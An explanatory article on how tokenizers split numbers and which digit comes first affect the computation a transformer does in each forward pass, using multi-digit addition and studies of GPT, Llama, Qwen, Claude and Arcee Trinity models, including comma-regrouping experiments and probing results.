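# How Number Tokenization and Output Order Change What a Transformer Can Compute in One Pass

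## What a transformer works out between one token and the next

A transformer is a type of neural network, and the dominant architecture behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). These models write text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes one run through a fixed stack of layers. Anything the token depends on must already be in the text or be computed during that run. So details that look like formatting, such as whether 803 is one token or three and whether the 8 or the 3 comes first, change how much work a single run has to do. Researchers often study this with addition, because the right answer is always clear and it is easy to tell which sums should be hard.

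### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which can be characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's help page on tokens gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English text per token. Some model families give every digit in a number its own token, while others put up to three digits in one token.

The 2024 paper *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* divides a GPT-style model into four parts. The first is an embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The second is a position encoding layer, which adds information about the token's position. The third is a stack of layers with the same design but separate parameters. The fourth is an output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

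In each layer, the attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the running vector at each position, so the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

A forward pass is one run through the transformer's layers, from first to last, and it produces one token. It uses the same number of layers to add 2 + 2 as to add two twenty-digit numbers. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this fixed number of layers.

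### Why results travel back down only as text

After producing a token, the model appends it to the text and runs again on the longer sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats this process as a chain of copies of the same network, where each copy's output feeds the inputs of later copies.

The new pass can use vectors from earlier positions through attention. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) explains the limit on this access: a layer can read what the layer just below it produced at earlier positions, but nothing from higher layers. If a partial result first appears at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, only layers 21 to 32 can use it at later positions. If it first appears at layer 32, no layer at any later position can read it directly.

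Information in the top layers can reach the early layers of the next pass only through the chosen token. The model turns the top vector into probabilities, picks a token from them, and feeds that token in at the bottom of the next pass. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. By the same arithmetic, a token that can only be one of the ten digits carries at most about 3.3 bits. If the early layers need anything else the top layers held, the model has to compute it again in lower layers or do without it.

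This is why written text matters for long calculations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through written tokens, which the model then uses as working memory. They see this as an opportunity for safety because people can read the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' "opaque serial depth" measures the length of the longest computation a model can do between two readable outputs.

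### One pass and a silent answer are different things

A transformer generates one token per forward pass, so a model answers "in a single forward pass" only if its answer is one token long. The phrase is also commonly used for any answer given without showing work. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) uses it as shorthand for a test with a short limit on output, and acknowledges that generating *m* tokens takes *m* passes.

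A silent answer is an answer with no written reasoning before it. Each token takes one pass, so a five-token answer takes five, and from the second pass on, the model can use the part of the answer it has already written. With one digit per token, the fifth digit can therefore depend on the first four, while the first digit has to be computed without any earlier part of the answer.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, adds more passes, often hundreds or thousands. It also gives the model a freedom it lacks when answering without written reasoning, and I think that matters.

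When a transformer answers without writing out its reasoning, each token it outputs has to be a correct part of the answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, a token can instead be part of a note, such as "carry 1", that later passes use but that doesn't appear in the final answer.

The few extra passes of a short answer do not change what kind of computation is possible. He and colleagues show that running a transformer a fixed number of times has the same sort of limit as running it once, and that only a chain that grows with the input can get past that limit. Sums are a slightly odd case because the answer gets longer as the numbers do, so the number of passes grows with the input.

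A bare answer such as "803" doesn't show that a model worked it out without writing any steps. According to OpenAI's page, reasoning models generate internal reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer text, so the "803" may follow a long written calculation.

### A sum whose carry runs the whole way

In 457, the 4 stands for hundreds, the 5 for tens and the 7 for units. To add 346 by the school method, we start on the right. The units give 7 + 6 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens give 5 + 4 = 9, and the carry makes it 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The hundreds give 4 + 3 = 7, and the carry makes it 8. The answer is 803.

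Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the method as a recursion. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units. Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i, and cᵢ the carry that comes into it, with c₀ = 0. Then:

- the answer digit is sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, the remainder after division by 10;
- the carry to the next column is cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋, the quotient rounded down.

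Each carry depends on the carry before it, so the leftmost digit of the answer can depend on every column to its right, as it does in 457 + 346. With 342 in place of 346, the answer is 799. Adding one to the units digit, to make 343, changes all three digits of the answer, which becomes 800.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) sorts columns by whether they carry. A pair of digits that adds up to 8 or less never carries, a pair that adds up to 10 or more always does, and a pair that adds up to exactly 9 carries only if it receives a carry. In 457 + 346, the units carry. The tens add up to 9, so whether they carry, and therefore the first digit of the answer, depends on the units. The hundreds add up to 7 and cannot carry, so the answer has three digits.

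When two numbers are added, the next column to the right determines whether a digit receives a carry, unless the two digits in that column add up to 9. Only ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits do, so a model can score well on random sums without following carries any further. Baeumel and colleagues found roughly this in models with single-digit tokens.

A transformer needs multiple layers to follow a carry in a single pass, because a step that uses another step's result has to come higher in the stack. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that small two-layer models split this work between their layers. The first layer mostly adds the digits that share a column. In the second, attention finds the positions that need a carried one, and the feed-forward part then adds it. Quirke and colleagues trained models of two or three layers that handle even long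 carries in a single pass, after adding extra examples of long carries to the training data.

### The same sum in three formats

The table lists what the model must compute in each pass if it writes the answer without intermediate steps. This depends on how the answer, 803, is split into tokens and which digit comes first.

| Format | Pass | Token | What the model must have worked out | Answer digits it can read |
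|---|---|---|---|---|
| One three-digit token | 1 | 803 | All three digits and both carries | None |
| Single digits, highest first | 1 | 8 | 4 + 3, and the carry from the tens, which depends on the units | None |
| | 2 | 0 | 5 + 4, and the carry from the units | 8 |
| | 3 | 3 | The last digit of 7 + 6 | 8, 0 |
| Single digits, lowest first | 1 | 3 | The last digit of 7 + 6 | None |
| | 2 | 0 | 5 + 4, and the carry from the units | 3 |
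| | 3 | 8 | 4 + 3, and the carry from the tens | 3, 0 |

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) point out in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that a model must finish all the computation a token requires within the pass that produces it. In their example, 347 + 231 = 578, no column carries, but a model with three-digit tokens must still compute all three digits in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens can leave the 7 and the 8 for later passes.

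Writing the answer one digit at a time, highest digit first, divides the work unevenly between passes. The first pass has to follow the carry from the units even though it writes only the 8, while the last pass has very little to compute. The 8 does help with the next digit, but only after the first pass has done the hard part. Since 4 + 3 is only 7, the 8 shows that a carry came in, and because 5 + 4 is 9, the tens must have come to 10. If the model writes 7 first and gives only the answer, without any working, it has no room to correct the mistake.

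Writing the lowest digit first, as taught in school, removes the hard first step. When the model reaches the hundreds, it can read the 0 it wrote in the tens. The tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, so the 0 means a carry came in, making 10, and a carry goes out to the hundreds. The same reasoning works at every column when adding two numbers of any length, so no pass needs digits from further back than the column just finished.

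### Positions and probes

Positional encoding is the signal that tells a transformer where each token stands in the sequence. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that, without this signal, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. The network therefore cannot treat 457 and 754 as different numbers if each digit is a token. For addition, the signal has to let the model pair digits with the same place value, such as the 5 in 457 and the 4 in 346.

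A probe is a small classifier trained to read a value out of a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers produce during a pass. For example, a probe could test whether the units digit of 803 is already available while the model is writing the 8. Barez and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that later layers use it, and that a failed probe may have been too weak to find it.

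### The practical question

How well a model answers without writing out steps depends heavily on the task. Kurtulush tested Qwen-2.5-32B, an older open model, on 800 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model got 39.9% right with a short output limit and 93.8% with written reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 94.5% with the short limit and 95.2% with written reasoning, so writing out the reasoning made almost no difference.

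The first step in predicting how a model will do on a new case is to check how its tokenizer splits numbers, because that determines how much of the answer the model must produce in each token. The next steps are to check which digit the model writes first and whether it can match digits by position, especially in numbers longer than those it trained on. If the model still fails, the cause may be a real limit on what one pass can compute, or it may only be something that training never taught, and the two lead to different predictions about the next model. Problems that chain several facts or steps need a separate check, because their intermediate results do not line up in columns. The last step is to test the model directly with written reasoning switched off. Together, these checks help predict which tasks the model can do without writing out its steps and which it still has to work through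 in readable text.

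## Checking how the model splits numbers into tokens

A tokenizer can cut the same digits in several ways, and the cuts decide which digits the model reads together and which it has to write together. There are four main schemes. They split 1234567 like this:

- byte pair encoding with no rule for numbers: depends on the vocabulary, for example 12|345|67
- single-digit tokens: 1|2|3|4|5|6|7
- left-aligned groups: 123|456|7
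- right-aligned groups: 1|234|567

Byte pair encoding is the usual way to build a vocabulary. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A number gets its own token only if it was common enough in that text. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of a vocabulary with a token for 710 but none for 711. *bpe blues +* gives another, in which 2500 is a single token, 3500 splits into 35|00 and 4500 splits into 4|500. A model with such a vocabulary has to learn addition separately for many different ways of splitting numbers. GPT-3 and Claude 2.1 both had this problem, according to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (Buckley, 2024).

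The other three schemes still use byte pair encoding for most text, but they add a rule that splits numbers first. Single-digit tokens need ten entries in the vocabulary. Groups of up to three digits need 1,110, one for every string of one, two or three digits, but they shorten the text, since a nine-digit number takes three tokens instead of nine. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose groups for this reason. *TokSuite* (2025) points out that groups of three suit arithmetic better than dates. Solar Open, a model designed for Korean, uses single digits so that numbers always split the same way, and *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) credits this with a significant improvement in arithmetic.

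A tokenizer produces left-aligned groups if it reads from the left and takes three digits whenever it can. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this behaviour in Llama 3.1, which splits 1000000 into 100|000|0. The drawback is that the value of a token depends on how many digits follow it. In 123|456 the first token stands for 123,000, but in 123|456|7 it stands for 1,230,000. With right-aligned groups, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the one before it holds the thousands.

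### Which models use which scheme

Developers of open models normally release the tokenizer with the model, and OpenAI publishes the splitting rule for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a software library, so anyone can look these up. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes GPT-4o's rule as left-aligned groups of three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits, while Qwen models use a separate token for each digit. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows how several models split the same sums. Right-aligned groups are less common, but Arcee AI uses them in its open Trinity models (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

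Anthropic does not disclose its tokenizer, so *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measures it using Anthropic's token-counting service. The test lengthens a number one digit at a time, up to forty digits. The token count rises at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on, which is consistent with a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits.

| Model | How it splits numbers | Source |
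|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Left-aligned groups of three | Meister |
| OpenAI's open models | Groups of up to three | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | Left-aligned groups of three | Zheng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | Groups of up to three, the same splits as GPT-4o | Reddy and colleagues |
| Qwen | Single digits | Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single digits | Reddy and colleagues |
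| Solar Open | Single digits | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| Arcee Trinity | Right-aligned groups of three | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 | Groups of three, alignment unknown | *Watermark Claims Under Test* |

Token counts can't show whether Claude's digit groups are left-aligned or right-aligned, because 123|456|7 and 1|234|567 both have three tokens. Buckley used a different method in 2024 and found right-aligned groups in Claude 3, but this may not hold for newer models. The software developer Simon Willison believes that Claude Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokenizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reconstructs Claude's splitting rule with the same one-to-three-digit groups as GPT-4o's, which would make Claude's groups left-aligned.

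The evidence on Gemini conflicts too. Buckley listed Gemini 1.5 Pro among models that group digits from the left, while Reddy and colleagues show Gemini 2.5 Pro splitting numbers into single digits. Either Google changed the scheme between versions or one of the sources is wrong. Because the scheme may differ between versions, it needs to be checked for each one.

### Forcing right-aligned groups with commas

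The best-known evidence that alignment matters comes from Singh and Strouse, who tested OpenAI's models from 2023. OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so they controlled the split indirectly by putting commas in the numbers. The tokenizer has no tokens that mix digits with commas, so 8,302,080 has to split into the digit groups 8|302|080. Without commas, the same number splits into 830|208|0.

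The test used 90 random addition problems, ten for each pairing of lengths from seven to nine digits, so that each number to be added took three tokens. Before each problem, the model saw up to eight solved examples in the same format, with only the sum as the answer. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right without commas in the numbers and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 got 84.4% right without commas and 98.9% with them. The gap was wider with fewer examples. With one example, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% without commas and 95.6% with them.

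Adding commas changes more than how the digits are grouped, so Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations. One is that the models had seen many numbers with commas in training. They replaced the comma with a space, a period, a dollar sign or a hash sign, as in 8#302#080. Accuracy stayed about as high, even though people rarely write numbers with hash signs.

The other explanation is that commas add tokens, and each extra token gives the model an extra pass to compute with. Singh and Strouse tested this by putting commas in the left-aligned positions, as in 830,208,0, so that the number of tokens matched the right-aligned version. They also tried adding spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change brought accuracy up to the right-aligned level, and the misplaced commas often made it worse. GPT-3.5 sometimes treated the short last group as a mistake and padded it with zeros.

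This shows that GPT-3.5 got no benefit from extra tokens it had not learned to use, though filler tokens in recent models are a separate matter. Models can learn to use extra tokens through training. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without written reasoning in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. Putting a space between the digits raised accuracy from 1% to 89%, and the models used the positions of those spaces to compute the carry for the next digit.

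### Why the fourth digit was wrong

Singh and Strouse noticed that many of the errors came from sums where the answer had more digits than either addend. They wrote 1,300 new problems to test this, 100 for each possible combination of lengths. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both addends. When the answer was the same length as one of the addends, it got about 94% right, with 56 errors in 900 sums.

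Of the 400 sums with longer answers, GPT-3.5 got 33 right and gave two answers that were invalid or had the wrong length. In all of the other 365, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference to accuracy.

One of their own examples, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, shows what is special about the fourth digit. With left-aligned groups, the model has to compute:

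830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

The first tokens of the addends, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and a carry from the next pair, 208 and 945, makes this 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, so the model writes 118 and the 3 has to start the second token. The second token is therefore 315, which combines the 3 from the first pair with the 15 from the second. GPT-3.5 always got the first digit of this token wrong.

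If the first addend starts with a 2 instead of an 8, the answer keeps the same length as the addends:

230|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 583|153|6

Now each token of the answer comes from the pair in the same position, plus a carry at most. Commas give this kind of match for the original sum as well:

8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

The extra digit just makes the first group longer, and all the other groups stay where they were.

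GPT-3.5 seems to have picked the fourth digit almost at random, judging by the probabilities it gave to possible answers. OpenAI's interface shows the five most likely tokens at each step. When the answer was longer than the addends, the model was about as uncertain as in a choice among ten options with a slight preference for some. The correct token was in the top five in about half of the failed sums. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model could compute the last two digits of the second token but picked the first almost at random.

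GPT-3.5 failed when the groups in the answer lined up with neither addend, but misalignment between the two addends doesn't cause the same failure. Six of the nine length combinations in the 900 easier sums, or 600 sums, paired addends of different lengths, such as eight digits and seven, so their left-aligned groups didn't line up with each other. Even if all 56 errors fell in those 600 sums, GPT-3.5 still got more than 90% of them right.

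Nearly all the remaining errors, with or without commas, put the last digit of a token off by one. That digit receives the carry from the next group, which the model has not yet written. Right-aligning the groups therefore solves the problem of matching digits, but the model still has to look ahead for carries.

### Letting the model rewrite the problem

GPT-3.5 could regroup the digits if it wrote them out. Singh and Strouse showed it examples in which the reply first repeated the problem with commas and then solved it. Given a new problem without commas, GPT-3.5 did the same, and it was almost as accurate as when the problem had commas from the start.

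Accuracy rose less when the examples put commas only in the answer, without repeating the problem first. The model also needed the problem itself in right-aligned groups. Baeumel and colleagues later trained their own models and varied the input and output splits separately, which bears on how much each answer token must encode.

The repeated problem is a short piece of written reasoning. It adds no information, but later passes can read its digits in groups that match those in the answer. Singh and Strouse conclude that the models could convert between the two groupings in text but did not do so within a forward pass.

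### Larger and newer models

Scale reduced the effect but did not remove it. The gap was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. They suggest that larger models are better at overcoming a bad split. In both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most of the lost accuracy still came from problems whose answers were longer than the addends.

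Others have repeated the comparison on later models. Buckley gave each model 300 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, again using commas and eight solved examples. Zheng and colleagues worked without commas, changing the tokens directly in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asking it to add and subtract ten-digit numbers. The model therefore had no familiar commas to help it, and it had no extra tokens either, because a ten-digit number takes four tokens with either alignment. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports a similar change to Llama 3 8B.

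| Model | Left-aligned | Right-aligned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 75.6% | 97.8% | Singh and Strouse |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 84.4% | 98.9% | Singh and Strouse |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 98% | Buckley |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% | Buckley |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 79.1% | Hugging Face |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 70.2% | Zheng and colleagues |

Each study used different sums, so scores can be compared only within a row. Right-aligned groups scored higher in every row, even though all six models had trained on left-aligned ones. Hugging Face found a clear gain only for addition, with no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division. Buckley also tested two Claude models that he believed already used right-aligned groups. Without commas, Claude 3 Haiku scored 99% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100%.

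GPT-4o's gain of about four points suggests that the effect is small in stronger models, at least on sums of this size. With numbers of 18 to 20 digits, its gain was 6.6 points. The evidence on models from 2025 is less direct. Reddy and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 arithmetic problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Some of the models did at least as well with ordinary commas as with plain digits. But the researchers did not compare left-aligned with right-aligned groups, so their results don't show how much alignment still matters in these models.

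### What builders did with the finding

Singh and Strouse wrote that the ideal experiment would train the same model several times, changing only how it splits numbers. Hugging Face came close to this with models of about 1.45 billion parameters. On arithmetic with three-digit numbers, single-digit tokens scored 26%, right-aligned three-digit groups 11%, left-aligned three-digit groups 7% and plain byte pair encoding 6%. With five-digit numbers, single digits still scored highest, at 14%, compared with 5% for right-aligned groups. Tokenization was not the only difference between the models, because Hugging Face varied the number of layers to keep them the same size, and layers affect how much a model can compute in one pass. The comparison between right-aligned and left-aligned groups is fairer because both used the same vocabulary.

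Arcee kept groups of three for its Trinity models but aligned them from the right, and Sirovatka and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse's work as the reason. Aligning from the right is harder to do efficiently because the tokenizer has to find the end of the number before it can place the first cut, while a tokenizer that cuts from the left can simply take three digits at a time.

Arcee first used a search pattern that looked ahead from each position to check whether the remaining digits would divide evenly into threes. This works well for ordinary numbers, but some training documents contained very long strings of digits. The pattern scanned the same digits repeatedly, so splitting a single document could take minutes.

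The team replaced the pattern with three steps. The first cuts any run of digits into pieces of at most 510 digits. The second splits off the first one or two digits of a piece if its length isn't a multiple of three, and the third cuts the rest into groups of three. These steps split every number of up to 510 digits the same way the old pattern did, so Arcee could make the change without retraining the models.

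Meister's *TokEval* scores how closely a tokenizer's cuts match those of right-aligned three-digit groups, which builders can check before training a model. For 1234567, the ideal cuts come after the first and fourth digits. Right-aligned groups score 1. Left-aligned groups, with cuts after the third and sixth digits, score 0. Single digits score 0.5, because they include both ideal cuts and four others. The score alone is a poor guide to arithmetic, since single digits can't be misaligned and did best in Hugging Face's comparison. Meister trained models with dozens of tokenizers and found that a higher score went with better prediction of code, but not with significantly better results on a test of writing short programs.

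Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, proposes labelling each right-aligned group with its place value. The number 1234567 becomes 1m 234k 567, with m for millions and k for thousands. The model would no longer have to work out from the position of 234 that it stands for thousands. In one version the labels are separate tokens, which adds only ten tokens to the vocabulary. In the other, each group and its label form a single token, which adds as many as 10,000. The second version uses fewer tokens per number, but the model would have to learn that 234k and 234 contain the same digits. Nobody has shown that either version helps, and Chetverina's paper leaves experiments to future work.

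### Finding out a model's scheme and changing the split

If the tokenizer is public, the quickest check is to paste a few numbers into it. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) recommends Tiktokenizer, a web page that shows the split as you type. A seven-digit number is a good test because left-aligned and right-aligned groups split it in different places, while a six-digit number looks the same in both. It also helps to try several numbers of the same length, because if they split differently, the tokenizer has no special rule for numbers.

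When a model's tokenizer is private, a token-counting service, such as Willison's Claude Token Counter for Claude models, can partly show how it splits numbers. If the count goes up with every digit added to a number, each digit is its own token. If it goes up with every third digit, the tokenizer groups digits in threes.

To find the alignment, Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy only the number 1000 and limited the length of the reply. Claude returned nothing with a limit of one token, "1" with two, and "1000" with three. So the number split into 1|000, after an extra token that Buckley could not identify. A model with left-aligned groups would have returned "100" with two tokens. If this test is repeated on a reasoning model, the reasoning should be switched off, because hidden reasoning tokens may use up the limit.

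Adding commas is the easiest way to change the split. If a model groups digits from the left, writing 1,234,567 instead of 1234567 makes it group them from the right. Singh and Strouse's results suggest using commas in both the problem and the answer, and showing a few solved examples. Which separator they used made little difference in their tests, but they always gave eight examples. Reddy and colleagues found the lowest accuracy with the European style, which uses periods between groups and a comma for decimals. They suggest that models associate digits separated by periods with internet addresses. Adding examples raised accuracy with unfamiliar formats by 20 to 60%.

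Commas can't improve the grouping in a model that already splits numbers into single digits, and they may do harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse on formatted numbers in Reddy and colleagues' tests. It is also risky to force single digits on a model that learned groups of three, for example by putting spaces between the digits. Hugging Face tried single-digit tokens on Llama 3 without retraining it, and accuracy dropped quickly after the first few digits.

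Users of an open model can change the tokenizer itself. Hugging Face published a few lines of code that split numbers into groups of three digits from the right before the usual tokenization steps, so that 42069 becomes 42|069. This adds no tokens and needs no retraining.

For a model whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, it is worth running the same sums with and without commas before judging what the model can work out silently. If the commas make a large difference, the model can do the addition, but the way its tokenizer split the numbers was interfering.

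## Working out how much of the answer each token must carry

A tokenizer splits the numbers a model writes as well as the numbers it reads, so it determines how many digits of an answer the model must produce in each pass. To write 578, a model must produce all three digits in one pass if it uses three-digit tokens, but only one digit per pass if it uses single-digit tokens.

A random guess at a three-digit answer is equally likely to be right whether the answer is one token or three single-digit tokens. One guess among 1,000 tokens is right 1/1,000 of the time, and three guesses among ten digits are all right 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 of the time.

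Splitting an answer into digits changes the feedback a model gets during training. A language model learns by predicting the next token. After each prediction, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the correct token, and training adjusts the model to lower it. A three-digit answer produces one loss if it is a single token and three if each digit is a separate token, one for each digit and the pass that predicted it.

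Baeumel and colleagues build their 2026 paper on this difference. They argue that tokenization, which researchers usually treat as a way of preparing the input, also determines the task a model learns, because it fixes what each pass must produce. When a model gets a whole-number token wrong, they write, the loss doesn't show which digits were wrong and gives no partial credit for the correct ones.

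Training can still give some partial credit when a token holds several digits. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model has worked out that a three-digit answer starts with 57 but doesn't know the last digit. If it gives a probability of 0.1 to each token from 570 to 579, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, compared with ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for a blind guess among 1,000 tokens. A single-digit model that is certain of the 5 and the 7 and guesses the last digit has the same total loss.

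The disadvantage of three-digit tokens is that all thousand start out as unrelated labels. The model has to learn from examples that 578 and 579 share two digits. With single-digit tokens, both numbers start with the tokens 5 and 7.

### Varying the input and the output separately

Ordinary models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so a difference between two models could come from either input or output tokenization. Baeumel and colleagues varied the two separately in small transformers with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, trained from scratch to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. Each model read the problem as either single digits or whole-number tokens, and wrote the answer in either format, which gives four combinations. All four shared one vocabulary, and only the answer tokens counted towards the loss.

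Each number was written with its ones digit first, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The models that output one digit per token therefore never had to work out carries in advance.

The training curves show that models learned quickly and reliably when they output single digits, whatever the input format. When they output whole numbers, they learned less reliably, and their performance depended on their random starting values.

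The accuracy figures are less clear-cut. They come from 500 sums that the models had not seen in training:

| Problem | Answer | Whole answer right | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Single digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

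On these figures alone, the output format doesn't look decisive. The two mixed combinations have similar accuracy, and accuracy drops clearly only when both the problem and the answer use whole-number tokens.

The choice of models probably explains this. Baeumel and colleagues trained 180 models for each combination, with different settings and random starting values, but the table averages only the five most accurate checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). They chose these because they needed models that could do the task for probing. The figures therefore show how well each combination can do at its best, but not how often it fails.

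In the last row, 14.7% of all answers were wrong and 14.3% had a wrong units digit, so nearly every mistake involved the units. This is the easiest digit in the school method because it needs no carry. But when one token represents the entire number, the token doesn't show its last digit, so the model has to learn each token's last digit from examples.

When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the highest digit first, accuracy depended more clearly on the output format. They selected the four best checkpoints for each combination of input and output format. Those that wrote the answer in single digits all scored 100%, whichever way they read the problem. Those that wrote it as a whole number scored between 92.8% and 100% if they read the problem in single digits, and between 87% and 93% if they read it in whole numbers.

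The repeat also shows roughly how noisy the results are. For a model that reads and writes whole numbers, reversing the digits only relabels the tokens, so the rise in these models' average from 85% to 90% must come from chance and the choice of checkpoints. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

The experiment also does not show that the input format never matters. Its numbers had at most three digits, so the digit groups could not be misaligned as they were in Singh and Strouse's tests.

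### What a model has worked out before it writes

If each pass only has to produce one token, training pushes a model to compute what that token requires but puts no direct pressure on it to compute the rest of the answer early. Baeumel and colleagues call this the minimal computation hypothesis. A model may still be capable of computing more, since the hypothesis is only about what training rewards.

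The test used probes at the equals sign, the last token the model reads before it answers. Each probe predicted one digit of the answer from the activations at one layer. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

In models that wrote single digits, lowest first, the probes could decode the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed close to chance at every layer. A failed probe doesn't prove that a digit is absent. In models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. The format of the problem made little difference, except that when models used whole numbers for both the problem and the answer, a linear probe decoded the units digit poorly and a more flexible probe did much better.

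Writing the highest digit first creates a conflict between what training rewards and what the task needs. The loss still covers only the current digit, but in 457 + 346 = 803 the 8 depends on carries from columns that the model will write later. If the hypothesis is right, the model should work out something about those columns, though only as much as the current digit needs. The probes fit this. The table shows how often they could read the later digits in models that wrote single digits:

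| Problem | Digit of the answer | Lowest digit first | Highest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Second | 11% | 29% |
| Single digits | Third | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | Second | 12% | 69% |
| Whole numbers | Third | 18% | 56% |

The models behind the 29% figure got every test sum right, so the figure is not a sign of failure. To write the hundreds digit, a model has to compute whether the tens column carries, but it doesn't have to compute the tens digit itself. The second digit is easier to read than the third, as expected if most carries depend only on the next column.

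The gap between 29% and 69% is harder to explain, since both groups of models wrote their answers in the same format. Here the input format clearly affected the models' internal representations. One possible reason is that a whole-number token packs all its digits into one vector, so when the model retrieves the hundreds digit, it also retrieves information about the lower digits.

The conflict may also affect reliability. When a model writes the highest digit first, the loss doesn't directly measure whether it got the carry right. The model learns to follow carries only as far as this helps it predict the current digit, and long carries are rare in random sums. Baeumel and colleagues suggest this may be why language models tend to look only one digit ahead, but they leave testing the idea to future work.

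### Three-digit tokens in larger models

Results from tiny models trained only on short sums may not apply to production models. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge this and do not predict how large the effect would be in larger models. Their argument also does not cover answers that follow written reasoning or later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning that scores a whole solution.

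They do cite indirect evidence from an earlier study of production models, in which Baeumel and other colleagues found a separate pathway for each digit position in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in models with single-digit tokens. Each model used the same tokenizer for input and output, so the difference could come from either the input or the output tokenization.

Llama 3 8B puts up to three digits in a token, which allows a more direct test of what one pass can do. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, gave the base model addition problems with answers from 200 to 999 and read only the first token of each reply. About 99% of the answers were right, so this model can compute three digits and the carries between them in a single pass.

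Yan also found where in the pass this happens. Yan ran two problems through the 32-layer model, copied the vector at the last position from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and let the pass continue. The model gave the answer to the problem the vector came from when the vector was copied at layer 17 or later, but never when it was copied at an earlier layer.

By then the model had also finished collecting information from the rest of the problem. Switching off attention from layer 18 onward barely changed accuracy, while switching it off from layer 16 or earlier reduced accuracy to about zero.

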